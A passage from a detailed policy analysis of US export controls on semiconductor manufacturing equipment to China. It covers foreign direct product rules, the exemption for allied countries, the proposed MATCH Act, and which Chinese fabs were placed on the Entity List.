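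Whichever side is right, a court is unlikely to strike the rules down. The International Court of Justice would need US consent to hear a case. At the World Trade Organization, the United States could block any ruling against it by appealing to an appellate body that has no judges, because the United States has blocked their appointment. In US courts, a company would have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear prohibition in the statute. When a textile company on the Entity List made a similar argument in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, the federal appeals court in Washington read the 2018 Act broadly at a preliminary stage. A company can contest a penalty in court only after BIS has taken action against the company.

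### Tracing chips and designing out American parts

BIS's presumption reduces the work of tracing chips for sellers who accept that their tools are covered, but makes it nearly impossible for sellers who dispute this. A small toolmaker in Malaysia, for example, would have to investigate semiconductor companies many times its size that have no duty to answer its questions. Putting this burden on sellers also makes enforcement easier, because they can't avoid the rule simply by not asking about their chips.

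The rules also change the incentive to design out American parts, which companies had warned about in 2022. Under the usual threshold, if a $10 million machine contained $3 million of controlled US parts, replacing just $600,000 of them with foreign parts lowered the US share to 24% and took the machine outside the de minimis rule. For the tools and buyers covered by the new rules, this no longer works if the machine still contains a chip made with American equipment.

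A toolmaker could now avoid the rules only by finding chips from production lines without the relevant American tools. That is much harder, so the "contains" test probably makes toolmakers less likely to design around the rules in the short run. In the long run, it gives companies a reason to want such production lines, which China already has its own reasons to build. Toolmakers in exempt countries have less reason to design around the rules, since they usually don't need a US license for these sales.

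There is little direct evidence of how companies have responded. *Out of Control* warns that they may stop relying on US technology, but it argues from legal risk rather than from examples. The Bureau of Industry and Security had received 13 public comments on the December rule by March 15, 2025, the day after the deadline, and does not appear to have published a response. The commenters included the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China.

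After the Chinese chipmaker SMIC became subject to US restrictions in late 2020, the American toolmaker Applied Materials stood to lose more than $1 billion a year in sales, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* (2026). To keep SMIC as a customer, the company began building machines in Massachusetts, then shipped them partly finished to its South Korean subsidiary with nearly all the remaining parts. The subsidiary completed and tested them. Applied Materials reasoned that this made the machines foreign products, outside both the de minimis rule and the foreign direct product rules of the time.

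Between November 2020 and July 2022, the subsidiary shipped or tried to ship about $126 million of equipment to SMIC this way. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions. BIS did not need a foreign direct product rule for this case because it considered the machines American throughout. In its order, quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials*, BIS called the further assembly and testing in South Korea "of no moment".

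The case shows the gap that BIS wanted to close with the December 2024 rules, but not whether those rules work, because the shipments came before them. If Applied Materials had designed and built the machines in South Korea from local parts, its argument would have been much stronger. Wiggin and Dana note that BIS has not explained how much foreign work or content makes a machine foreign. That question now matters less for a listed chipmaking tool with a US-origin chip, sold to a marked fab, because the tool is subject to the EAR either way.

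The place of manufacture still affects whether the seller needs a license. The Footnote 5 requirement, as BIS wrote it in December 2024, covers shipments from South Korea only for 3B993 tools, and only if South Korea has no equivalent control. An American-owned factory in Malaysia would need a license to send SMIC a foreign-made 3B991 machine, but the text of that provision would not require one for the same company's factory in South Korea.

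## The exemption for Japan, the Netherlands and other allies

BIS brought some chipmaking tools made abroad under US law, then exempted most shipments from 33 countries. A Dutch company can therefore sell SMIC an inspection machine without a US license, while an American-owned factory in Malaysia needs a license to ship one containing the same chips. The exemption followed months of negotiation in which the United States threatened to apply its rules to its allies' toolmakers as well.

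### The negotiations of 2024

The Netherlands and Japan already had controls of their own. Japan had required licenses for 23 types of chipmaking tool since July 2023, and in September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring them for some deposition and DUV lithography machines. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, has never sent China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). But ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, kept selling less advanced machines to Chinese fabs and maintaining the ones they had already sold.

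In July 2024, US officials reportedly told the Japanese and Dutch governments that they were considering a foreign direct product rule for Tokyo Electron's and ASML's machines. The threat was credible because the machines depend on American technology and BIS did not need either government's consent.

The Dutch government wanted to decide on Dutch exports itself and said it would take ASML's economic interests into account. Japan also worried about retaliation from China, whose officials had reportedly warned that they would respond to new Japanese controls by cutting off minerals that Japan's carmakers need.

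The governments announced no joint agreement, so the bargain can only be inferred from what each did next. On September 6, 2024, the Netherlands announced a license requirement for two older DUV models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The United States had claimed jurisdiction over such machines since November 2023, through its zero de minimis threshold for one class of lithography machine, but only if the exporting country did not control them itself. The Dutch requirement therefore returned the licensing decision to the Dutch government. In December the United States granted the exemption, and in 2025 Japan and the Netherlands both added tools to their control lists. US officials had also asked both countries to stop their companies from servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs, but neither agreed.

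ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that Japan and the Netherlands have implicitly accepted American use of the foreign direct product rule to stop smugglers from moving banned tools through third countries. The exemption is consistent with this, since it covers shipments from Dutch or Japanese territory but only some shipments by Dutch and Japanese companies from elsewhere.

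The Bureau of Industry and Security's more formal reason for the exemption was that the exempt governments belong to multilateral export control regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, and have the legal power to control the most important tools. South Korea also belongs to Wassenaar but is not exempt, so membership cannot be the whole explanation.

### Who is exempt, and from what

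The 33 countries are Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and 29 countries in Europe. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list, although all five have factories that make chipmaking tools or parts for them. Several of these factories belong to American companies, including Lam Research, which builds machines in Malaysia, and KLA, which builds them in Singapore and Israel. A blanket exemption for the five countries would have let American toolmakers supply SMIC from their plants there, which may be one reason BIS left them out.

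The exemption works differently under the two new foreign direct product rules. The equipment rule covers the more sensitive tools going to any buyer in China. A seller in one of the 33 countries needs no US license under this rule unless its headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a D:5 country. An American company's German subsidiary can also use this exemption, as long as its machine is subject to US law only because of the new rules.

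Sellers in a country that is not on the list also need no US license under the equipment rule if that country has implemented equivalent controls on the same tools. As with listed countries, the exemption excludes sellers with Chinese parent companies. Singapore, for example, could exempt its exporters by passing its own controls, without waiting for BIS to add it to the list of 33 countries.

The exemption excludes companies with a Chinese ultimate parent, so a Chinese company cannot obtain it by buying a firm in an exempt country. If a Chinese group took over a German maker of deposition machines, for example, the German company would then need a BIS license, as well as any license Germany required, to ship a machine covered by the equipment rule to Shanghai. A minority Chinese shareholder does not have this effect, because the exclusion depends on the ultimate parent.

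The Footnote 5 rule, which covers most other chipmaking tools when a marked fab is involved, considers both the place of shipment and the owner:

| Tool shipped from | Seller's ultimate parent is in | US license needed for |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 33 exempt countries | Any country except Macau or the D:5 countries | No tools |
| One of the 33 exempt countries | Macau or a D:5 country | 3B993 tools |
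| South Korea, or another A:5 country that is not exempt | Any country except Macau or the D:5 countries | 3B993 tools, unless the country has equivalent controls |
| A country outside A:5, such as Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan or Israel | An exempt country | 3B993 tools |
| A country outside A:5 | Any other country, including the United States and South Korea | All tools that the rule covers |

The exemption applies only to tools that the new rules brought under US law. If a Dutch machine contains enough US parts to exceed the ordinary de minimis threshold, the seller still needs a license under the usual Entity List restrictions to ship it to SMIC from any country.

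### Three sales to a marked fab

SMIC wants to buy the 3B993 inspection machine from the earlier examples. The machine is subject to the EAR because it contains a Taiwanese controller chip and SMIC has a Footnote 5 designation.

A Dutch company that builds a chipmaking machine in the Netherlands and ships it to Shanghai doesn't need a US license if it has no Chinese parent, because the Netherlands is exempt. It may need a Dutch license, depending on what the machine can do.

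The same Dutch company also makes the machine at a plant in Singapore. Shipping it from there requires a US license, because Singapore is outside Group A:5 and the machine is classified under 3B993. If SMIC orders a simpler 3B991 machine instead, the plant can ship it without a license because its parent company is Dutch. An American-owned or South Korean-owned plant in Singapore would need a license for both machines.

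Sending the inspection machine through Rotterdam would not qualify the Dutch company for the exemption, because the EAR treat goods in transit as an export to their final destination. The company would have to make the machine in Europe. Having a Dutch parent also does not exempt the Singapore plant from the equipment rule, which covers tools such as the etcher for through-silicon vias. The plant needs a US license to send the etcher to any Chinese buyer, unless Singapore has equivalent controls.

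A South Korean company can ship the 3B991 machine from its home factory without a US license. It needs a license to ship the 3B993 inspection machine from there unless the South Korean government adopts an equivalent control on 3B993 tools. Neither exemption applies to machines the company makes at a plant in Singapore.

The inspection machine is equally useful to SMIC in all three cases. The rules treat the cases differently because Washington expected some governments to act on their own, so the exemption's effectiveness depends on the controls those governments adopt.

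### What the Netherlands and Japan control themselves

On January 15, 2025, six weeks after the American rules, the Dutch government announced that companies would need a license from April 1 to export certain measuring and inspection machines, in addition to the lithography and deposition equipment it already controlled. Japan proposed new controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and quantum technology on January 31, and they took effect in late May.

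Japan and the Netherlands acted within half a year, mostly by adding tools to a list. Their systems differ from the American one in how they treat buyers. The Dutch license requirement depends on the machine and applies to exports outside the European Union in general. The Dutch government can refuse a license because of the buyer, but it has no equivalent of the US Footnote 5 rule, which restricts even fairly simple tools for particular fabs. Japan publishes a list of foreign end users of concern, but mainly to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

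Under the exemption, a Dutch company can sell an uncontrolled machine to a fab on the US Entity List. An American company that makes the same machine in California needs a US license because the fab is on the list.

The gap in servicing is probably more important. ChinaTalk reports that the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs even if they could no longer sell the same equipment there. American toolmakers cannot do this in advanced Chinese fabs. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' sites to calibrate machines, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. Without a ban on servicing, a fab can keep using the machines it has, even if an export ban limits how many it can add.

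### Whether the exemption moved business to allied companies

American toolmakers feared that their foreign competitors would take the sales they lost. China's share of each company's revenue is a rough test of whether this happened. The table uses each company's fiscal year, which ends in March for Tokyo Electron, June for Lam and KLA, October for Applied Materials and December for ASML.

| Company | Fiscal year ending in 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
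|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials (US) | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research (US) | 26% | 42% | 34% |
| KLA (US) | 27% | 43% | 33% |
| ASML (Netherlands) | 26% | 36% | Nearly a third |
| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | About a quarter | 44% | Just over 40% |

ASML's figure for 2025 comes from Politico, as cited in Stanciuc, and the rest come from the companies' own financial reports. All five companies became much more dependent on China by 2024 and less dependent in 2025. The American companies' dependence fell further, by 7 to 10 percentage points, which at first sight supports the complaint.

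The pattern is weaker in dollars. Lam's Chinese sales stayed at around $6.2 billion and KLA's at a little over $4 billion, and China's share of their revenue fell mostly because they sold more elsewhere. Only Applied Materials had a large drop, from about $10.1 billion to $8.5 billion. Early in 2025, the three companies expected the latest restrictions to cost them about $1.6 billion in sales: $700 million for Lam, $500 million for KLA and $400 million for Applied Materials. This was about 8% of their fiscal 2024 sales in China. Some of the lost sales may have gone to Chinese toolmakers instead of allied ones, and some customers may have bought less.

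ASML is also a poor test of the theory, even though it dominates the political debate. No American company makes competing lithography machines, so ASML had few American sales to take over. Tokyo Electron would be a better test because it competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition. But its fiscal year ended in March 2025, only three months after exporters had to start complying with the new rules.

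By 2026, China provided only about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026). ASML's sales outside China were growing with demand for AI chips, so its Chinese sales did not necessarily fall as much as their share of revenue. Still, the lower share makes it hard to argue that the exemption gave ASML a lasting boom in China.

In an October 2025 report, the bipartisan House Select Committee on China made the most detailed case that the rules treated toolmakers unequally. It found that Chinese customers bought $38 billion of equipment from these five companies in 2024, about 39% of the companies' combined sales. Purchases had risen by 66% since 2022, which implies a 2022 total of about $23 billion. The committee blamed part of the increase on differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules, which let foreign toolmakers sell to Chinese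 companies that American toolmakers could not supply.

Those sales, almost all made before the December 2024 rules, show that the gap already existed when BIS decided to leave much of it open. They can't be used to measure the exemption's effect. Three of the five companies are American, and their sales to China rose steeply too, so much of the growth must have come from trade that the United States also allowed.

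### Coalition first, or equal treatment

Those who want equal treatment argue that the United States has penalized its own companies by acting before its allies. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, released by Baumgartner's office, quotes Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican: "This status quo puts American companies last." According to ChinaTalk, Washington repeatedly adopted stricter controls and gave the Netherlands and Japan time to follow, and many in Congress think the allies have had enough time.

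Companies argued in 2022 that a control does little for security if China can buy comparable foreign tools, which also supports the complaint. The complaint is strongest for servicing, where the difference is clear and has lasted for years. ChinaTalk reports that servicing tools in China provides up to 25% of an allied company's income, but that looks too high for ASML, whose entire Chinese business is only about a fifth of its revenue. The 25% may refer to servicing worldwide.

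The main argument for putting the coalition first is that allied governments are better able to enforce the controls on their own companies. Dutch officials can inspect a shipment in the Netherlands, question ASML's managers and prosecute them under Dutch law. American officials need Dutch cooperation for most of this. If the United States imposes its law on allied companies, it might lose some of that cooperation, and it would give those companies another reason to replace American components.

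Europe has resisted this kind of pressure before. In 1982, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop working on a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. European governments told companies to continue, and the administration withdrew the sanctions a few months later, according to ChinaTalk. In ChinaTalk's view, the allies would react less strongly today, because they have known about the American demands for years and because chipmaking tools matter mainly to particular companies, while Western European leaders saw the gas as a matter of national security.

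Reiners is more skeptical of coercion. He points out that European governments do not share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI, and that Europe benefits when Chinese models compete with those of the closed American labs. On this view, the allies want narrower controls than Washington does, and more time alone would not change that.

Events since December 2024 partly support both sides. The allies extended their export control lists in 2025, which they might not have done under an American order. But the exemption has not ended servicing, and ordinary American diplomacy seems unlikely to end it while the exemption is unconditional.

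### How the MATCH Act would make the exemption conditional

Congress has considered replacing the exemption with a deadline. House members introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* on April 2, 2026. Senator Ricketts and three other senators from both parties introduced a Senate bill of the same name on April 13 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

As introduced in the House, the bill would have banned exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The bill also named five Chinese companies for tighter restrictions. MeriTalk lists them as CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and the NAND maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC).

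The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22, as it announced in House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). A replacement text offered at that meeting, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies more time. It sets out these steps, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

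1. Within 90 days, the Commerce and State Departments, working with Energy and Defense, identify the "key chokepoint" tools and the Chinese facilities that warrant controls. Diplomats start asking allies to adopt matching rules at once.
2. By day 240, the departments either certify that every allied country that makes such tools has adopted the controls, or give Congress a list of those that have not.
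3. Commerce then has to extend US controls to shipments from the countries on the list. One method that the text suggests is to remove the existing license exemptions for allies.
4. Commerce can postpone the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if allied governments are taking concrete and verifiable steps.

If the bill became law on December 31, 2026, a 150-day deadline would fall on May 30, 2027. Under the replacement text, the allies would have until August 28, or October 27 with the extension. In November, Stanciuc still gave the period as 150 days, so the deadline may depend on which text Congress adopts.

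The replacement text sets a stricter standard for allies than current American practice. It defines a countrywide control as a license requirement with a presumption of denial for a covered tool going anywhere in China. The only general exception is for existing factories owned by companies from outside China and the other countries of concern. An American company selling a 3B001 tool to an unlisted Chinese fab that makes only older chips would therefore lose the case-by-case review it gets now.

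The covered tools would include everything in 3B001 and 3B002. For DUV lithography, the text uses the description in 3B993 without one condition, which appears to be the limit on overlay error. If so, the countrywide ban would cover immersion machines regardless of how accurately they align layers, but it would not cover dry machines.

Suppose ASML wants to sell an older immersion machine to an unlisted fab in China that makes 28-nanometer chips. ASML currently needs at most a Dutch license. If the Netherlands missed the deadline, ASML would also need an American license, which BIS would presumably refuse. If the Netherlands met the deadline, the Dutch government would refuse the license itself. The Netherlands could keep its own licensing system only by using it to block the sales that Washington wanted blocked.

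The text also requires a license for servicing at key Chinese facilities, and it defines servicing broadly enough to include remote troubleshooting, software updates and training. Those facilities include advanced-node fabs, all plants of Chinese toolmakers, and plants of certain named companies, which ChinaTalk identifies as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. Including toolmakers would extend to allies the American policy of keeping parts from companies that might replace foreign equipment.

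### What a servicing ban could do

ChinaTalk reports that some experts believe advanced machines in China would stop working within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron withdrew. Its own analysis is more cautious, because most of the engineers who maintain the machines there are Chinese and could keep doing so for a new employer. Subcontractors also already do some of the work.

Parts would be harder to replace than people. A DUV machine periodically needs a new excimer laser, its light source, and the authorized suppliers are ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. The Chinese company RSLaser might supply lasers instead, and unauthorized suppliers sell copies of other parts. ChinaTalk concludes that nobody really knows how long the machines would last. China could replace many foreign etching and deposition tools, though perhaps with slower ones and not all at once. But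 it has no good replacement for ASML's lithography machines.

According to Stanciuc, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limits on sales would only push Chinese competitors to build their own tools faster. Dassen has an obvious commercial interest in this view, since *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reports that up to $9 billion of the company's sales are at risk. But China already has strong reasons to build lithography machines, so in its first few years the MATCH Act would probably set back China's existing fabs more than it would speed up that effort.

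### The bill's place in the defense bill, and European opposition

The MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until November 2026, when reports about Nvidia AI chips being smuggled to China strengthened support for tighter controls. Reiners wrote on November 18 that Congress seemed set to add it and two other bills to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to pass than one on its own. The House had already passed its version on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

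Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach three export-control bills to the package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed.

The Dutch government objected mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico in November that such measures were "unacceptable between partners", because each country should set its own export rules. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the proposal "extremely unwise" and looked for support elsewhere in Europe.

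Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to a Politico report relayed by Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake, since the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML. After the meeting, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, demanded that controls between allies be "agreed, not imposed", according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (2026).

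Šefčovič also defended Europe's export controls as effective, with "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). Even perfect enforcement would not address the main American complaint, because Washington objects to sales and servicing that European law permits.

China might also punish European governments for controls that Washington forced on them. Reiners expects Beijing to make an example of the Netherlands if ASML stops servicing its Chinese customers' machines. He also notes that the White House could decide how strictly to apply the act. President Trump might choose not to enforce its toughest provisions for the sake of relations with China, but ASML would then depend on his successors doing the same.

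The replacement text would also expire after five years unless a later Congress renewed it, although ChinaTalk describes the bill as nearly permanent because a president could not cancel it alone.

By December 8, the bill's prospects had become less certain. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered it too broad and expected it to be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time for the defense bill, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support for further limits on exports to China. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to spend December 9 and 10 in Washington trying to block it.

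## Which Chinese chip factories were named, and which were not

BIS gave 16 Entity List entries, including SMIC's, a Footnote 5 designation, which extends the license requirement to many tools made abroad. For example, a Malaysian factory needs a US license to sell SMIC an inspection machine. BIS left CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, off the Entity List.

### The 16 marked entries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) marks 16 entries, of which ten are chip manufacturers and six do research and development.

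| Marked entry | New or existing | BIS's stated ground | License policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Existing | Foreign-made items could support its production of advanced-node chips | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for some 200 mm equipment |
| SMIC Beijing, SMIC North, SMIC South | Existing | Same | Presumption of denial |
| Fujian Jinhua, PXW, Shanghai Integrated Circuit Research and Development Center | Existing | Same | Presumption of denial |
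| SMIC Advanced Technology R&D (Shanghai), Northern Integrated Circuit Technology Innovation Center (Beijing) | New | Acquired or tried to acquire US tools or parts that could support advanced production at listed companies' fabs | Presumption of denial |
| SwaySure, Pengxinxu | New | Risk of contributing to Huawei's efforts | Presumption of denial for the more sensitive tools, case-by-case review for other items |
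| Si'En Qingdao | New | Same | Presumption of denial |
| Wuhan Xinxin | New | Risk of becoming involved in advanced-node chips | General standards for chip factories, plus a license exception |
| Zhangjiang Laboratory, Shanghai Integrated Circuit Equipment & Materials Industry Innovation Center | New | Work on advanced-node chips and on chips for military use | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Microelectronics | New | Support for advanced-node chips and military modernization, and work with listed parties | Presumption of denial |

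The committee that controls the Entity List can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. To add a company, the committee must have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has been involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

BIS said it named SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En Qingdao because of the risk that they might contribute to Huawei's efforts to support the Chinese government's goal of making advanced chips at home for military modernization. BIS did not claim that any of the three had already made such chips or that Huawei owned them, and it published no evidence of a link to Huawei. The addresses in the rule show a connection only between SwaySure and Pengxinxu, which both use floors 54 to 56 of the same building in Shenzhen.

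SMIC's innovation center in Beijing is on the first floor of Building 9, 18 Wenchang Avenue, which is also the address of SMIC North. SMIC North had been on the Entity List since 2020, but the center had not. Before December 2024, a supplier could therefore look up the center, find no entry and deliver a machine to a building that SMIC North also used. The same was true in Shanghai, where SMIC's research arm is one floor above an office of SMIC South.

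The 2022 control on supplies to advanced fabs already covered much of this trade, but only if the supplier knew what the fab made. CSIS reports, citing industry sources, that SMIC, Huawei and others kept buying American equipment through shell companies and partner firms that deceived the exporters. Named listings are also easier to use for Dutch and Japanese officials, who have fewer staff to investigate what a buyer makes.

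### How the license policy differs from one fab to another

Suppose an American company wants to sell a simple etching machine classified under 3B991. If the buyer is SMIC North or Si'En Qingdao, the company has to apply for a license and can expect BIS to refuse. If the buyer is SwaySure or Pengxinxu, BIS reviews the application case by case, because the machine is not among the more sensitive tools listed in their entries, which include everything in 3B993 and 3B994 and much of 3B001. If the buyer is Wuhan Xinxin, the company may not need to apply.

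For SMIC itself, how BIS reviews license applications depends on wafer size. Modern fabs use wafers 300 millimeters across, which have 2.25 times the area of the older 200-millimeter kind. BIS reviews applications case by case for items designed for 200-millimeter wafers and going to a plant that processes them. Such plants mostly make older products, such as power-management chips. Applications for machines designed for 300-millimeter wafers face a presumption of denial, even if SMIC wants them for 28-nanometer chips.

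This was a large change from December 2020, when BIS listed SMIC. BIS then set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometers or less, and reviewed everything else case by case. Few items met that test, because most of the machines in a 7-nanometer line can also make 28-nanometer chips.

The new entries also remove most of the flexibility in the general policy for Footnote 5, because a policy in the buyer's own entry overrides it. SMIC's entry includes such a policy, so the Malaysian factory would gain little by arguing that a Japanese competitor can sell SMIC an equivalent machine. Only Wuhan Xinxin's entry seems to allow that argument.

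Seven more SMIC entries, including its subsidiaries in Shenzhen and Tianjin, received a stricter license policy but not a Footnote 5 designation. American suppliers need a license to sell them anything subject to the EAR. A foreign-made 3B993 machine can still go to their older fabs without a license if it contains no US-origin chip and little other US content.

### License Exception RFF

BIS created License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility (RFF) for fabs that are on the Entity List but do not currently make advanced-node chips. It applies only to fabs whose entries mention it, and in December 2024 the only such fab was Wuhan Xinxin (XMC), a subsidiary of the NAND maker YMTC.

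The exception covers simpler equipment, such as most of 3B991, and excludes everything in 3B001, 3B002, 3B993 and 3B994. It lifts only the license requirement that comes from Wuhan Xinxin's own entry. If another listed company takes part in the sale, or the supplier knows the fab will use the machine for advanced chips, the supplier still needs a license.

Suppose an American company wants to ship the simple etching machine on March 1, 2027:

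1. By January 15, 45 days earlier, it has to send BIS the buyer's name and address, a description of the machine, the price and the expected shipping date.
2. If the fab installs the machine on April 10, the supplier has to report this by May 10.
3. Every year, the supplier has to confirm that the fab is not using the machine to produce advanced-node chips.
4. If the supplier learns that the fab has started to do so, it has one business day to tell BIS.

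The Bureau of Industry and Security expected 306 advance notices a year under the exception, or about six a week for a single company. By comparison, it expected all the changes to the Entity List to produce 200 more license applications a year.

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS analysis, considered the exception a serious mistake. Wuhan Xinxin was publicly planning a large expansion in HBM, and Allen's industry sources described it as perhaps the most important channel through which YMTC's network had obtained American equipment. He expected Wuhan Xinxin to buy machines for older chips and later use them for HBM, when BIS could do little about it. He also feared that the industry would ask for the same exception for every fab that BIS listed in future.

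Allen's objection is stronger for the many ordinary machines that an HBM line needs than for the most advanced ones, which the exception doesn't cover. Wuhan Xinxin could combine the ordinary machines with controlled tools it had bought before BIS listed it. BIS anticipated part of this problem by barring suppliers from using the exception to install, maintain or repair those older tools. Allen also acknowledges that the company faced stricter rules than it had before it was listed.

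The yearly confirmation may matter more now than in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 includes HBM from Wuhan Xinxin, and HBM counts as advanced-node DRAM. If Wuhan Xinxin is producing HBM, suppliers can no longer use the exception for the fab that makes it.

### When two buildings count as one fab

BIS's practice of counting each building as a separate "facility" creates a problem when a company puts an advanced fab next to an ordinary one. SemiAnalysis described two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, through which an automated overhead track can carry wafers. The two buildings worked as a single clean room, but US regulations treated them separately, and one was on the Entity List.

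Such a bridge is useful because an advanced chip does not need advanced machines at every step. The transistors and lowest wiring layers have the finest features, while the upper layers are much coarser. A fab could make the fine layers in the first building, then send the wafers across the bridge for the coarser ones. A supplier to the second building might then be told, truthfully, that all its machines were for older processes.

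BIS responded with Red Flag 27, which requires a supplier to treat both connected buildings as advanced unless BIS clears the customer's building in an advisory opinion. The test depends on a physical connection, so a company could avoid it by trucking wafers between the buildings in sealed containers. This would be slower than an overhead track and risk damaging the wafers, but chipmakers already ship wafers between sites. The supplier would still need a license if it knew about the arrangement, but there would be no bridge to serve as a warning sign.

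CSIS is also concerned about BIS's advisory opinions, which its industry sources said had greatly expanded legal sales of chipmaking tools to China in recent years. BIS usually writes these opinions without consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and rarely publishes them, so a company can get a connected building cleared without other agencies or competing suppliers knowing why. Publishing the opinions with the commercial details removed would reduce this problem.

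### Why CXMT was left out

CXMT was the most important omission, because CSIS considered it and Wuhan Xinxin the only Chinese companies with a credible path to advanced HBM. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) noted that the additions also left out subsidiaries of Huawei.

In the rule, BIS did not explain the omission. Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls ‘Under Pressure From Japan’* cites a Bloomberg report that the United States originally considered listing CXMT and 11 other Huawei suppliers. The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported that Japan played a crucial role in keeping CXMT off the list, and the South China Morning Post gave a similar account. Tokyo Electron was a major supplier to CXMT, which had nearly tripled its production capacity in two years and was buying huge amounts of equipment.

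This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. DIGITIMES relied on unnamed sources in China's supply chain, and CSIS calls the DIGITIMES report unconfirmed. Japan's reported objection is a little puzzling, because Tokyo Electron could have kept shipping most machines from Japan without a US license even if BIS had listed CXMT with a Footnote 5 mark.

Japan still had reasons to object. Listing CXMT might have led it to cancel orders with Tokyo Electron, since a fab that cannot buy one type of American machine may have no use for more Japanese ones. A listing would also have increased the pressure on Japan to refuse export licenses of its own. American toolmakers also had an interest in keeping CXMT off the list, since they were selling to it too. In ChinaTalk's *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, Allen describes the package as the result of negotiations among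 US agencies, industry and foreign governments, particularly those of Japan and the Netherlands.

BIS partly closed the gap in January 2025 by tightening the definition of advanced-node DRAM and extending the Footnote 5 rule to unlisted fabs that make such DRAM. A supplier that knows a machine is for CXMT's HBM line now faces much the same rules as if CXMT had a Footnote 5 designation on the Entity List. But CXMT can still buy less sensitive equipment for its older production without a license, and the supplier has to work out what each building makes. An Entity List entry would have covered all of CXMT's buildings.

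That same month, the Defense Department added CXMT to its list of Chinese military companies, as TrendForce reported. Unlike the Entity List, that list does not restrict exports.

BIS put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022. Two years later, it gave a Footnote 5 mark to YMTC's subsidiary Wuhan Xinxin but not to YMTC itself. The January 2025 extension did not cover YMTC's NAND lines either, because it left out NAND. If our Malaysian factory's inspection machine had no US-origin chip and little other US content, the factory could sell it to YMTC for a NAND line without a US license, but would need one to sell it to Wuhan Xinxin.

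BIS also took a smaller step against two chipmakers it did not list, CSMC and Shanghai Huahong Grace, by removing them from the Validated End-User program. Their suppliers lost a standing permission to ship certain goods, but could still sell the two companies anything that did not ordinarily require a license.

### Subsidiaries and the affiliates rule

A company on the Entity List can set up an unlisted subsidiary in days, but US officials have to find the subsidiary, gather facts about it and win a committee vote before they can add it to the list.

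BIS tried to solve this problem with its affiliates rule of September 30, 2025, which covers companies at least half owned by listed ones. For example, if SwaySure owned 60% of an equipment-buying company in Hefei, suppliers to that company would need the same licenses as suppliers to SwaySure. Suppliers would have to investigate the company's shareholders as well as search for its name.

The affiliates rule would do less about Huawei's network. BIS's stated reason for listing SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En Qingdao was that they might help Huawei, not that Huawei owned them, so the rule would not have covered them on those grounds. A company on the Entity List could also avoid the rule by cutting its stake in a subsidiary to 49%, or by having a friendly investor set up the purchasing company. Suppliers would still have to look for warning signs.

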